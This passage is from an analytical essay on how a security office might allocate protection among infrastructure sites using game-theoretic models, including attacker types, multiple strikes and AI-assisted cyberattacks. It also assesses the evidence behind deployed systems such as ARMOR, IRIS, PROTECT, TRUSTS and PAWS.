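In *matching pennies*, two players each pick one of two sides. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the asymmetric version, one of the winning combinations pays extra. A player's equilibrium odds of picking each side depend only on the opponent's payoffs, so raising a player's own prize shouldn't change that player's behavior. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), however, all six models tested shifted toward the side with the bigger prize, by almost the same amount. Quantal response predicts this kind of shift. But the game mainly tests whether a player can randomize well, and an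 attacker who has already seen the coverage has no need to randomize.

Many other studies measure how many steps ahead a model reasons about its opponent, an approach called level-*k*. Yang and colleagues rejected that approach for security games because the attacker sees the defender's plan and doesn't have to guess it. This limits what an office can learn from work such as *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which treats each model as having a fixed depth of reasoning. The paper's review of earlier research is more useful here because some of those studies found that models become more deterministic as they become more capable, which would mean rising precision in quantal response terms.

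*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a similar result. Agents based on Google's Gemini Pro, told to maximize their own profit and ignore future rounds, gave their best responses apart from small random deviations. Choosing a target from a list of sites, values and coverage is an even simpler calculation, and an agent could write a short program to do it. Defenders would be unwise to count on an attacker with such an agent making arithmetic mistakes.

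Models have done worse at other strategic tasks. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Stronger models have appeared since that result in May, and dividing troops is closer to the defender's job than to the attacker's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that measured differences between models and people in strategic games, and the differences vary in direction. For instance, an early model shared money more fairly than people do, while models competing on price charged more than the equilibrium predicts.

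Researchers have started to fit quantal response models to AI. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the same family of curves to language models and to a panel of people, and *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a version for games between people and AI. These estimates need careful interpretation. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also estimates a precision for each model but does not compare it with human values, because the precision only measures how sharply the model's choices react to a particular payoff formula.

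A model's choices also depend on its instructions. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025), language models played attackers and defenders, and the results changed with the personality they were assigned and with whether they were told the game would repeat. A precision estimated for one model under one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for the same model used by a different criminal. The criminal may also choose the target personally and use AI only to break in, in which case the human experiments still apply.

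AI attackers are more likely to be wrong about the inputs to their calculations, such as what a site is worth or whether a weakness is real. Models in the Horizon3.ai paper made this kind of error when they fell for planted traps. Such errors could also be less varied than people's. If 100 gangs each make their own mistakes, their attacks will be spread across the targets, roughly as quantal response assumes. If they all ask the same model, they may all make the same mistake. In the two-team game, this could turn an average of −2.08 per attack into −4.67 for every attack. An average over many human players is a poor guide to that risk. It is more useful to limit the damage from each possible mistake, as Match does.

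## What attackers want and how many targets they can strike

Most of the calculations so far assume that the office knows what each site is worth to the attacker, and that the attacker strikes only one site. In practice an office has to guess what attackers want, and AI tools make it easier to strike several sites at once.

### Several kinds of attacker

Suppose three kinds of attacker might strike the four sites. A state preparing for war wants to do as much damage as possible, so it values the sites as the office does. An extortionist wants an owner who will pay quickly, and C, perhaps a hospital, is the best prospect. A vandal wants attention, so it prefers D, the best-known site. The table uses invented numbers to show what a successful attack is worth to each attacker.

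| | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office's loss | | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Gain to a state | 45% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Gain to an extortionist | 40% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Gain to a vandal | 15% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The office has to commit to one plan before it knows which attackers it will face, and each attacker then strikes the site that best serves their own goals. Game theorists call this a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game.

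The state causes 47.1 in expected damage under the levelled allocation. The extortionist strikes C and also causes 47.1, and the vandal strikes D and causes 20, so the average is 43.0. The office could instead put 0.2 of its unit on A and 0.8 on C. The state would then cause 80 at A or B, but the extortionist would still strike C and cause only 10. The average would again be 43.0.

The two plans tie only because the loss at C is 50. If the office estimates that loss at 52, the second plan is better. If it estimates 48, the levelled allocation is better and C's share drops from 0.80 to 0.04. A two-point error in the estimate can therefore move three-quarters of the budget.

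That error adds little to the average loss, because near the tie both plans do about equally well. A wrong guess about what attackers want can add much more. Under the second plan, the extortionist expects 18 from C and 10 from B. If B is really worth 20 to the extortionist, the extortionist attacks B instead and does 80 in damage rather than 10. The average loss rises from 43 to 71. The levelled allocation is safe from this mistake because it depends only on the office's own losses. Under it, a single strike does at most 47.1 in expected damage, whatever the attacker wants.

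Levelling the office's own losses is different from Powell's advice to level what the attacker stands to gain. In a game from Korzhyk and colleagues, the two approaches lead to different coverage. The defender has one team to protect three targets. The attacker finds the targets equally attractive, but catching the attacker is worth 1 to the defender at the first, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. Levelling the attacker's gain means covering each target a third of the time, which gives the defender an average of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on which target is attacked. Levelling the defender's own results means covering the targets 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time, which gives an average of 6/11 whichever target is attacked. A defender who isn't sure of the attacker's values has reason to prefer this guarantee.

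The probability of each attacker type is also hard to estimate. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were linked to about 75% of them. If a state attacker were that likely, levelling would clearly be best in the example. But state attacks probably make up a larger share of the incidents a national agency sees than of those a small utility sees. "State" also covers both spies who want to stay hidden and saboteurs who want to shut a plant down, and these belong in different rows of the table.

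### Why several types are hard to plan for

A computer can find the best plan by checking every combination of responses, such as "the state strikes B, the extortionist C and the vandal D", and solving a linear program for each. Three types and four sites give 4³ = 64 combinations. Ten types and 100 sites give 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰.

Better methods skip most of the combinations, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that no fast method can guarantee a plan close to the best one unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk explain in *Catcher-Evader Games* that many shortcuts for games with one attacker type don't work for games with several.

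Small problems can still be solved. ARMOR, a program that schedules police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, allows for several attacker types. A state office with 30 plants and three attacker types would have 27,000 combinations, each of which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second. The office is more likely to lack good estimates than computing power.

### Planning with ranges

Sinha lists several families of methods for defenders who don't know the payoffs exactly. The simplest uses intervals, which require only the lowest and highest plausible values for each payoff. The defender treats a site as a possible target if it could be the attacker's best choice for some values within the ranges, and picks the plan that minimizes the worst loss across possible targets.

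Suppose the office knows that it faces the extortionist. Its best guess is that C is worth 90 to the extortionist and each other site 10, but C could be worth anything from 80 to 100 and each other site anything from 5 to 20.

| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Loss if the best guess is right | Worst loss within the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the best guess | 0.04, 0.04, 0.89, 0.04 | 5.4 | 96.4 |
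| Best for the ranges | 0.08, 0.08, 0.77, 0.08 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Levelled | 0.53, 0.41, 0.06, 0 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

The first plan protects C so well that an extortionist who values A at 20 would attack A instead. The second protects C slightly less, so C remains the best target for any values in the ranges. This adds 6.1 to the loss if the guess was right but removes a possible loss of 96.4. Knowing the ranges is also much more useful than having no information, since levelling leaves a loss four times as large.

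A second family of methods minimizes *regret*, which is how much more the defender loses under a plan than it would have lost had it known the attacker in advance. Suppose the office faces either the state or the extortionist and has no idea which is more likely. The levelled allocation has zero regret against the state but a regret of about 42 against the extortionist. Coverage of 1/3 at A, 1/6 at B and 1/2 at C loses 66.7 to the state and 25 to the extortionist, a regret of about 20 in each case, and no plan has a smaller worst regret. Whether to use this plan depends on what the office will be held accountable for. A plan that risks a loss of 66.7 may be hard to defend if 47.1 was available, even if it does better against extortionists.

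A third family of methods is for defenders who can estimate the probabilities of the attacker's values but don't fully trust those estimates. These methods look for the plan that does best under the least favorable of several plausible sets of probabilities.

A defender could also learn attackers' values by watching what they strike. Gan, Guo and colleagues showed in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can exploit this by acting as if it had different values. In the example, an extortionist who first struck whatever a state would strike could lead the office to adopt the levelled allocation. An attack on C would then be worth 84.7 to the extortionist, compared with 18 if the office had put 0.8 of its unit there.

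Small errors don't always matter this much. In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the rewards and penalties in their model after computing a defense, and the defender's results changed only in proportion. Large changes in results happen when a plan relies on keeping one site only slightly more attractive than another.

### More than one strike

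The number of strikes matters even if the office knows exactly what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker values the sites as the office does and can strike several at once. The attacker chooses the sites with the highest expected losses, and the office's expected loss is their sum.

| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C, D | One strike | Two strikes | Three strikes | Four strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
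| Levelled | 0.53, 0.41, 0.06, 0 | **47.1** | **94.1** | 141.2 | 161.2 |
| Mostly A | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 64 | 114 | **134** | 154 |
| Everything on A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 130 | 150 | **150** |

The bold figures are the lowest that any division of the unit can achieve. With two strikes, the attacker hits two of the three levelled sites. Levelling is still best, because moving coverage from one of these sites to another would only make the attacker switch to the less protected one.

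With three strikes, the attacker can hit all three levelled sites, so coverage can do little to deflect strikes elsewhere. B and C will be struck under any sensible allocation, and the third strike goes to A or D, whichever has the higher expected loss. Each tenth of a unit of coverage at A saves 10 until, at 0.8 of the unit, the expected loss there falls to 20, the same as at D. Any more coverage at A would only send the third strike to D, so the last 0.2 goes to B, where each tenth saves 8.

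With four strikes, the attacker hits all four sites, so protecting one can't divert an attack to another. Each tenth of a unit saves 10 at A, 8 at B, 5 at C and 2 at D, so the office should put everything on A, as it should against lightning. The product of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a sound guide again because the threat to every site is 1 whatever the office does.

If some sites take more units to protect than others, the office should rank sites by the loss prevented per unit. Suppose full protection takes two units at A, because its controllers are old, and one unit at each other site. Each unit then prevents a loss of 50 at A, 80 at B, 50 at C and 20 at D, so the office should protect B.

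An office that doesn't know how many strikes to expect should lean towards levelling. If the attacker can strike either one site or all four, levelling is best unless the chance of four strikes is above 44%, and putting everything on A is best only if that chance is above 80%. Compared with the best plan, levelling adds 11.2 to the loss if the attacker turns out to have four strikes, while putting everything on A adds 32.9 if the attacker has only one.

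Some offices don't need to know how many targets an attacker can strike. In the earlier example of lasting improvements, spending 0.61 at A and 0.39 at B is best for any number of strikes from one to four, because each bit of spending goes where it prevents the most loss. The number of strikes matters most when protection has constant returns, as with a team that rotates between sites.

The number of strikes also affects how much to spend in total. In the earlier example with many identical sites, a successful attack cost 100 and a unit of hardening cost 5. With 100 sites and one strike, the office should harden none of them. With 25 strikes, each site has a one-in-four chance of being hit, and the office should buy about 1.6 units for each. With 100 strikes, it should buy about three units for each, the same as for a single site that is sure to be attacked. Having many small utilities therefore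 justifies spending little on each only if attackers can strike just a small fraction of them.

### When strikes interact

Attackers who strike one site after another risk being caught before they finish. In the game that Mutzari and colleagues studied, a drone that meets a defender can't strike again, and the defender can track a drone after its first strike. If an attacker with four strikes faces the levelled allocation and has to stop once caught, its best order is D, C, B, then A, from least to most protected, and the expected damage is about 137 instead of 161. A remote intruder is harder to catch than a drone, but an alert that lets every site block the same method after the first attack would have a similar effect.

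Attackers may also choose how many targets to strike. *Effective Cost Allocation for Deterrence of Terrorists* (Lee Quan, 2007) models an attacker who divides a fixed budget between two sites, where more effort raises the chance of success. If the sites are alike, an attacker with a large budget strikes both, and one with a small budget strikes only the less protected one. An attacker always spends something on a valuable site with no protection, because in this model even the smallest effort succeeds there. Cheaper attacks have the same effect as a larger budget, so AI could increase the number of sites struck even if attackers' resources and aims stay the same.

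When the two sides' interests differ, a second strike can reverse the defender's priorities. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one team, which can cover one of two targets. The defender loses 1 if target 1 is attacked while uncovered and 2 if target 2 is, but the attacker always prefers target 1. If the attacker can strike only once, the team should cover target 1, because that is where the attacker will go. If the attacker can strike twice, it will hit both targets, so the team should cover target 2, where it can prevent the larger loss.

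Against a single strike, a defender with simple schedules can use the same coverage whether or not the attacker can see it, but this need not hold against several strikes. In another of the examples, one team defends three targets against two strikes. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while uncovered and 10 if it is covered. For target 2 or 3, the loss is 3 if uncovered and nothing if covered. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender can cover target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth, which leads the attacker to strike targets 2 and 3, for an expected loss of 5. If the attacker can't see the plan, covering target 1 doesn't deter an attack there and reduces the loss by only 1. The defender then does better to split the team's time equally between targets 2 and 3, and the attacker strikes target 1 and one of the others, for an expected loss of 12.5.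 A defender who faces several strikes may therefore have to estimate the chance of being observed.

Such games are also harder to solve. In *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium. It starts with few defenders and adds more while keeping the plans in equilibrium. They also prove that finding the defender's best commitment is NP-hard. This difficulty doesn't arise in zero-sum games like the four-site example, where the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium.

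### Attackers' capacity in 2026

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, an office can keep its estimates of what attackers want but should raise its estimate of how many sites they can strike.

The clearest measurements are of attack planning. The cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten AI models on attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the research included 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can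 download, succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and said that better supporting software could have improved their results.

These figures measure how well models plan an attack, not how well they could carry one out at a working plant. The researchers also gave the models objectives and information about potential targets, so the tests can't show which sites a model would choose on its own.

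On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with organizations in several sectors affected. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used no new kinds of weakness and gained no new abilities from their tools, which instead improved the speed, scale, persistence and cost of their attacks. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Attackers may so far be using AI mainly to try old weaknesses on more targets.

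The FBI described the same change in a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), about ARTEX, the attack program that Roh and colleagues tested against decoys. According to the alert, ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. One compromise of a backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The figure covers attempts, not successes, but it is far higher than the one or two strikes for which levelling is best in the four-site example.

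The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, warns of campaigns since at least October against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. None of these sources gives a number of strikes that an office could use in a model.

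The attacks closest to the office's problem hit water systems in the summer. The FBI reported attacks on utilities in at least seven states, and media reports suggested more than a dozen, according to the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026). The attackers targeted internet-connected controllers. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key role in these attacks, according to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). The damage was limited, though some towns had changes in water pressure and told residents to boil their water as a precaution. At about the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, which did not affect the wider power supply.

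It is hard to tell from these attacks how the targets were chosen. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. The attackers may have taken whatever they could reach. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, believed to be Iran-affiliated, that had been hitting controllers in water, energy and government facilities since at least March without needing to exploit a software flaw. Or the attackers may have wanted attention. A security executive quoted by Sabin said that infrastructure appeals to state hackers because even small disruptions can be highly visible. If so, a state may value D more than the damage there would suggest, like the vandal in the example.

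The two explanations call for different plans. If attackers hit every controller they can reach, taking one off the internet prevents a loss without sending the attack elsewhere, and the office should rank utilities by loss prevented per unit spent. If they want a certain number of visible disruptions, they will move to the next exposed town, and protecting one utility helps the others only once few exposed ones remain. We can't tell which explanation is right from a list of victims, because it leaves out the utilities that attackers examined and passed over. It would help to know whether attacks on exposed utilities rise after neighboring utilities disconnect their controllers, as Enders and Sandler looked for a rise in other attacks after airports installed metal detectors.

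## What happened when the models were used

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game to schedule checkpoints. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues built the scheduling system and five others.

| System | Intended user | What it allocates | First use or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog teams | 2007 |
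| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Armed marshals on international flights | 2009 |
| GUARDS | US Transportation Security Administration | Security activities inside airports | 2009 |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in ports | 2011 |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Ticket inspections on trains | 2012 |
| PAWS | Park rangers in Africa and Asia | Patrols against poachers | By 2017 |

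ARMOR, IRIS, GUARDS and PROTECT are defenses against terrorists, who attack so rarely that an agency may wait decades for a single attack. TRUSTS and PAWS deal with fare dodgers and poachers, who offend often enough for their offenses to be counted. How often offenses occur largely determines how much anyone can learn about whether the models work.

### Checkpoints and dog teams

The airport has too few checkpoints to cover every inbound road and too few dog teams to cover every terminal. ARMOR sets up a separate game for each time slot of each day, allows for several types of attacker, and computes the best probabilities for the police to commit to when placing checkpoints and dog teams. It then uses those probabilities to draw a random schedule, which officers see as a spreadsheet.

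Airport security experts wrote the formulas for the payoffs. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the formulas combine passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attack would bring, but the details are confidential. Officers can raise a terminal's payoff when they receive intelligence about it. They can also force a checkpoint, forbid one or edit the finished schedule. The program warns them if their changes produce a checkpoint it would almost never have chosen.

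Every change officers make moves the schedule away from the optimal odds, and habitual changes would give attackers a pattern to find. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely made any, but think the option still mattered because it helped the police trust the program. The police objected to the first dog-team schedules, which prescribed the patrols in great detail, and were happier with later ones that left them room to respond to events.

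Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's method with a schedule that gives every terminal the same odds. They used four of the airport's own games.

| Schedule | Dog teams | Average payoff to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 6 | −1.47 |
| ARMOR's method | 3 | 1.11 |
| ARMOR's method | 5 | 3.38 |
| ARMOR's method | 6 | 4.41 |

With the same number of teams, ARMOR's method can't do worse in this comparison, because it maximizes the score being compared, against the kind of attacker it assumes. The size of the gap is more informative. Three well-placed teams beat six evenly spread ones, and the four-site office would see a similar result. Half a unit of protection, allocated to level the highest expected losses, leaves a worst expected loss of 66.7, while a whole unit split equally leaves 75.

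A second simulation examined how the airport used to schedule checkpoints. Officers had rotated them among the roads with some random changes, and the records showed that they never used the same road two days running. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. This attacker could predict both a plain rotation and a random schedule that avoided repeats, and ARMOR's schedules gave the police higher payoffs than either. The payoffs were random numbers, so the size of the advantage means little, but the old records did contain a pattern that a simple program could exploit. It is unknown whether any actual attacker had noticed it.

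Police checkpoints turned up four drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. In January 2009 a single stop produced 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into these counts because the number of checkpoints changed over the period. Finds per vehicle inspected would be a fairer measure, but the paper gives the number of vehicles (285,589 by January 2009) only for the time after ARMOR arrived. Drug carriers also aren't the attackers in the model, and the police made no arrest in three of the seven gun cases they listed that January. The counts therefore don't establish that ARMOR's schedule led to more finds.

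Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. An outside panel of transport security specialists called the program a key part of the airport's defenses. Experts like these can judge whether a schedule is workable and hard to predict, but they know no more than anyone else about which attacks, if any, it prevented.

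### Marshals on flights

Tambe's lecture slides *Game Theory and Security* (2022) give an example in which 20 air marshals can be assigned to 1,000 flights in about 10⁴¹ ways. IRIS's method finds the best plan using only about 1,000 of these combinations.

Officials could not practically enter four payoffs for each flight, since a test with one week of flights would have required 10,284 numbers for 2,571 flights. With IRIS, they instead score general attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers in the test, and the system combines the scores automatically. Users can correct the value of any single flight but seldom need to.

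The attributes follow the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence. The formula's main fault is that analysts must predict which target an attacker will choose, but in IRIS the game makes that prediction. Whether this avoids the fault depends on what officials mean by threat. If they mean how much an attacker would value a flight, it belongs in the payoff. If they mean how likely an attack is given current guards, the score already includes a guess at what the game is supposed to calculate. The calculations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which meaning officials use.

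In a simulation with real flights and invented payoffs, assigning marshals with equal odds earned 81% of the payoff that IRIS's method earned. The service then reviewed IRIS internally, concluded that IRIS met its requirements and began a pilot in October 2009, but did not disclose the details to the developers. Tambe reports that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months.

The pilot's gain, whatever its size, probably came on top of a human schedule that was already partly random. According to *Aviation Security*, a summary from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, the Homeland Security Institute had already advised the service to choose flights less predictably, and the service had begun to act on this advice by October 2008. A press statement quoted by Teamcore (2008), Tambe's research group, also described some randomness as a key feature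 of the service's strategy before IRIS existed.

GUARDS was designed to help the Transportation Security Administration protect more than 400 airports. The agency's work includes many activities, such as patrolling the perimeter and screening cargo and employees, and an attacker might bring a bomb, a gun or a chemical weapon. GUARDS collects information common to all airports centrally and lets each airport add its own. An early version was on trial at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles in late 2009. Several years later, Tambe, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Computational Game Theory for Security* that they were still awaiting further results. In later overviews, the developers say only that the agency tested it.

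### Boats in ports

According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard considered every U.S. port as a place to try PROTECT. It chose Boston, where patrols began using the program in April 2011, and later added New York, Los Angeles and other ports. PROTECT sets when a patrol starts, which places it visits and what the crew does at each. It was the first of these systems to model attackers with quantal response, which allows for mistakes, instead of assuming they are perfectly rational.

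From 2013, PROTECT also scheduled escorts for ferries, which move at the same time as the patrol boats. A boat that can be in any of 10 places at each of 30 moments has 10³⁰ possible routes. The program assigns a probability to each move between two places at each moment, so it needs about 3,000 numbers instead of a list of every route. Tambe cites a proof that the resulting schedules are as good as those found by listing every route.

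PROTECT had a better evaluation than its predecessors because the Coast Guard supplied records of its real patrols. Tambe compares the Boston patrols before and after the program by area and day of the week, which is a clear improvement on simulating the old method. He reports a 350% increase in the defender's expected payoff. But the percentage is close to meaningless, because adding the same number to every payoff in the game would change it without changing anyone's choices. A rise from 2 to 9 is an increase of 350%, but if every payoff were 10 higher, the same improvement would be a rise from 12 to 19, or 58%. Expected payoffs can rank two schedules, but the 350% figure doesn't measure how much safer the port is. The 81% figure for air marshals has the same weakness.

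The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers analyze the patrols. Such a team can spot weaknesses that a model leaves out, such as a blind corner or a noisy engine, but it can't tell how many real attackers exist or whether any would have come to Boston. Tambe and colleagues mention the exercise but don't give a score.

### Why quiet years prove little

None of these evaluations counts prevented attacks, because attacks are too rare for their absence to be strong evidence that a schedule works. Suppose an airport would suffer an attack once every ten years on average under its old schedule, and a new schedule would halve that rate if it works. The chance of ten years without an attack is 37% at the old rate and 61% at the new one. Someone who initially gave the new schedule a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 62% after ten years without an attack.

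In November 2013, during the years when the police were using ARMOR, a gunman killed a security officer in a terminal at Los Angeles airport. This one attack is weak evidence that ARMOR's schedules were bad, because no schedule can guarantee that every attacker is stopped when there are fewer dog teams than terminals.

Even a large experiment could fail to show that a new schedule worked. Suppose half of 400 airports adopted one for ten years, and that an airport on the old schedule suffers a serious attack once in 500 years on average. The 200 airports on the old schedule would expect four attacks. If the new schedule halved the risk, the other 200 would expect two, but by chance they would still suffer as many attacks as the first group, or more, about 27% of the time. The experiment could also make the new schedule look better than it was, because an attacker deterred at one airport might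 attack one on the old schedule instead.

Jain and colleagues considered alternating between old and new methods at a single site but decided against it. Each phase would have to last months, and passenger numbers, politics and the number of plotters would have to stay constant throughout. Attackers watching the site would also see a mixture of the two methods, so they might behave differently than they would under either one. Pita and colleagues add an ethical objection, that half the time the police would knowingly use what they believed was the worse schedule. Both teams therefore combined simulations, laboratory games, police records and expert opinion. That is reasonable given the difficulty, but this indirect evidence can't replace a direct measurement.

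### When offenders come often enough to count

In their overview of security games, An and Tambe note that in counterterrorism models the game usually ends after one attack, and the defender doesn't learn from past attacks because there are hardly any. Poachers and thieves offend repeatedly, so the defender can collect a month of reports, update its model of the offenders, change the patrols and repeat.

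The number of logged attempts strongly affects how well an office can estimate attackers' precision, λ. Suppose one site is worth 14 points more to intruders than another, and an office logs 200 attempts at the better site and 100 at the worse one. Under quantal response, the ratio of attempts is e^(14λ), so λ = ln 2 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.05. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.07, which is narrow enough to plan with. Three attempts, two at the better site and one at the worse, give the same estimate but a range from −0.12 to 0.22. A negative precision would mean that attackers prefer the worse site, so three attempts are too few to show which site they prefer.

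When offenses are frequent, researchers can also test a model's predictions. They can fit the model to last year's records, predict where offenses will happen next and send someone to look. This is a much harder test than explaining old data, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of past records.

### Ticket inspections

Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro could board many trains without passing a barrier, and inspectors fined those who had no ticket. The TRUSTS model treats the inspectors as the leader and each passenger as a follower who has a fixed trip and compares the fare with the chance of a fine. It aims to maximize total revenue from tickets and fines. In *Using Game Theory in Public Domains*, an outside review of these systems, Špačková and Špaček (2020) report that the schedules deterred many evaders in simulations with real passenger numbers.

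When officers first used the schedules on real trains, they faced interruptions that the model had not allowed for. Lost travelers asked them for directions, and they sometimes had to make an arrest. After a single delay, an officer would miss the next train and could not follow the rest of the schedule. The developers rebuilt the model to allow for random interruptions and put the schedules on smartphones, which calculated a new route after each delay.

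They then ran a controlled trial over 21 days of patrols under matched conditions. Officers followed either a game-theoretic schedule or a baseline schedule combined with an expert's judgment. The researchers compared captures, warnings and violations found per 30 minutes, and Tambe reports that the game-theoretic schedules did better.

This is the strongest design in the group for comparing two ways of using the same officers, because little else differed between them. It measures how well the schedules found fare dodgers, but not how well they deterred them. Passengers had little chance to notice a change in inspections during 21 days divided between two methods. If a schedule did deter people, officers would eventually find fewer violations, so over a longer trial a fall in captures could be a sign of success.

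Another test used 90 officers on Los Angeles trains to compare schedules made by human experts with those made by TRUSTS, scoring the resulting security on 12 questions. TRUSTS outperformed the experts in this test too. Raters who know which schedule they are watching can easily be swayed, and Tambe's summary does not specify whether these raters knew.

### Snares in wildlife parks

PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares, which are wire traps for animals, and helps rangers decide where to patrol. It divides a park into one-kilometer squares and uses each square's animal density, habitat, slope and distance from rivers, roads and villages, along with records of past patrols. A patrol that finds no snares is better evidence that a square has none when it lasts hours than when it lasts ten minutes. PAWS therefore trains several predictors, each on records that meet a different minimum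 patrol effort, and combines them.

The first pilot sent rangers to two areas of nine square kilometers that they had seldom patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. These finds were encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison, so it can't show that the predictions helped. Rangers might have found snares in any neglected area.

The next test covered three parks, two in Uganda (Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls) and one in Cambodia (Srepok). In each park, the researchers chose 24 areas and sorted them by predicted risk. Over six months, they compared the number of snares found per square kilometer patrolled in the high-risk areas with the number in the others. Dividing by the area patrolled removes the most obvious bias, which is that rangers find more snares where they look more. Tambe presents the results as confirming that the model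 could tell high-risk areas from low-risk ones.

The best-known figure from Srepok is weaker evidence. Rangers there removed 101 snares a month in 2018 and 521 a month in 2019, when they used PAWS. Better predictions may explain the increase, but so could more patrols or more poachers. Rangers found 1,000 snares there in March 2021 alone, which could likewise reflect the program's success or more poaching.

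These trials also tested only whether PAWS could predict where the snares were. But a security game must also predict where poachers will go once rangers start patrolling those places, which a six-month comparison of fixed areas wasn't designed to test. If poachers simply move, rangers could remove many snares every month without saving many animals. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether snares increased in nearby low-risk areas after patrols increased in high-risk ones.

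### The claim of $100 million in savings

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, a paper Tambe co-wrote, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) say that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, citing two benefit-cost studies. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020) covers the airport patrols and the air marshals. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) covers ten research products for the Coast Guard.

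Both came out of work at CREATE, a USC research center that the Department of Homeland Security set up to study the risks and economics of terrorism. In *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) list the center's estimates in 2017 dollars. The net benefit is the benefit minus the cost.

| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Main source of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
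| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | Value of better security |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | Value of lower vulnerability |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | Police wages |

The estimates total about $594 million, well above the claimed "over $100 million". But IRIS accounts for 89% of that total, and only ARMOR's part consists mainly of money that somebody might have saved. Tambe's slides list all three estimates under the heading "Savings".

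Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, shows how the center calculated ARMOR's benefit.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Four teams before ARMOR, at regular pay | $5,390,028 |
| Two teams with ARMOR, at regular pay | $2,695,014 |
| Wages saved, with a quarter of the hours at overtime rates | $3,031,891 |
| Extra drug and weapon seizures | $145,000 |
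| Total benefit | $3,176,891 |

This totals $31.8 million from 2008 to 2017, or $30.7 million after costs. The median in the earlier table is slightly lower because the center also varied the inputs at random.

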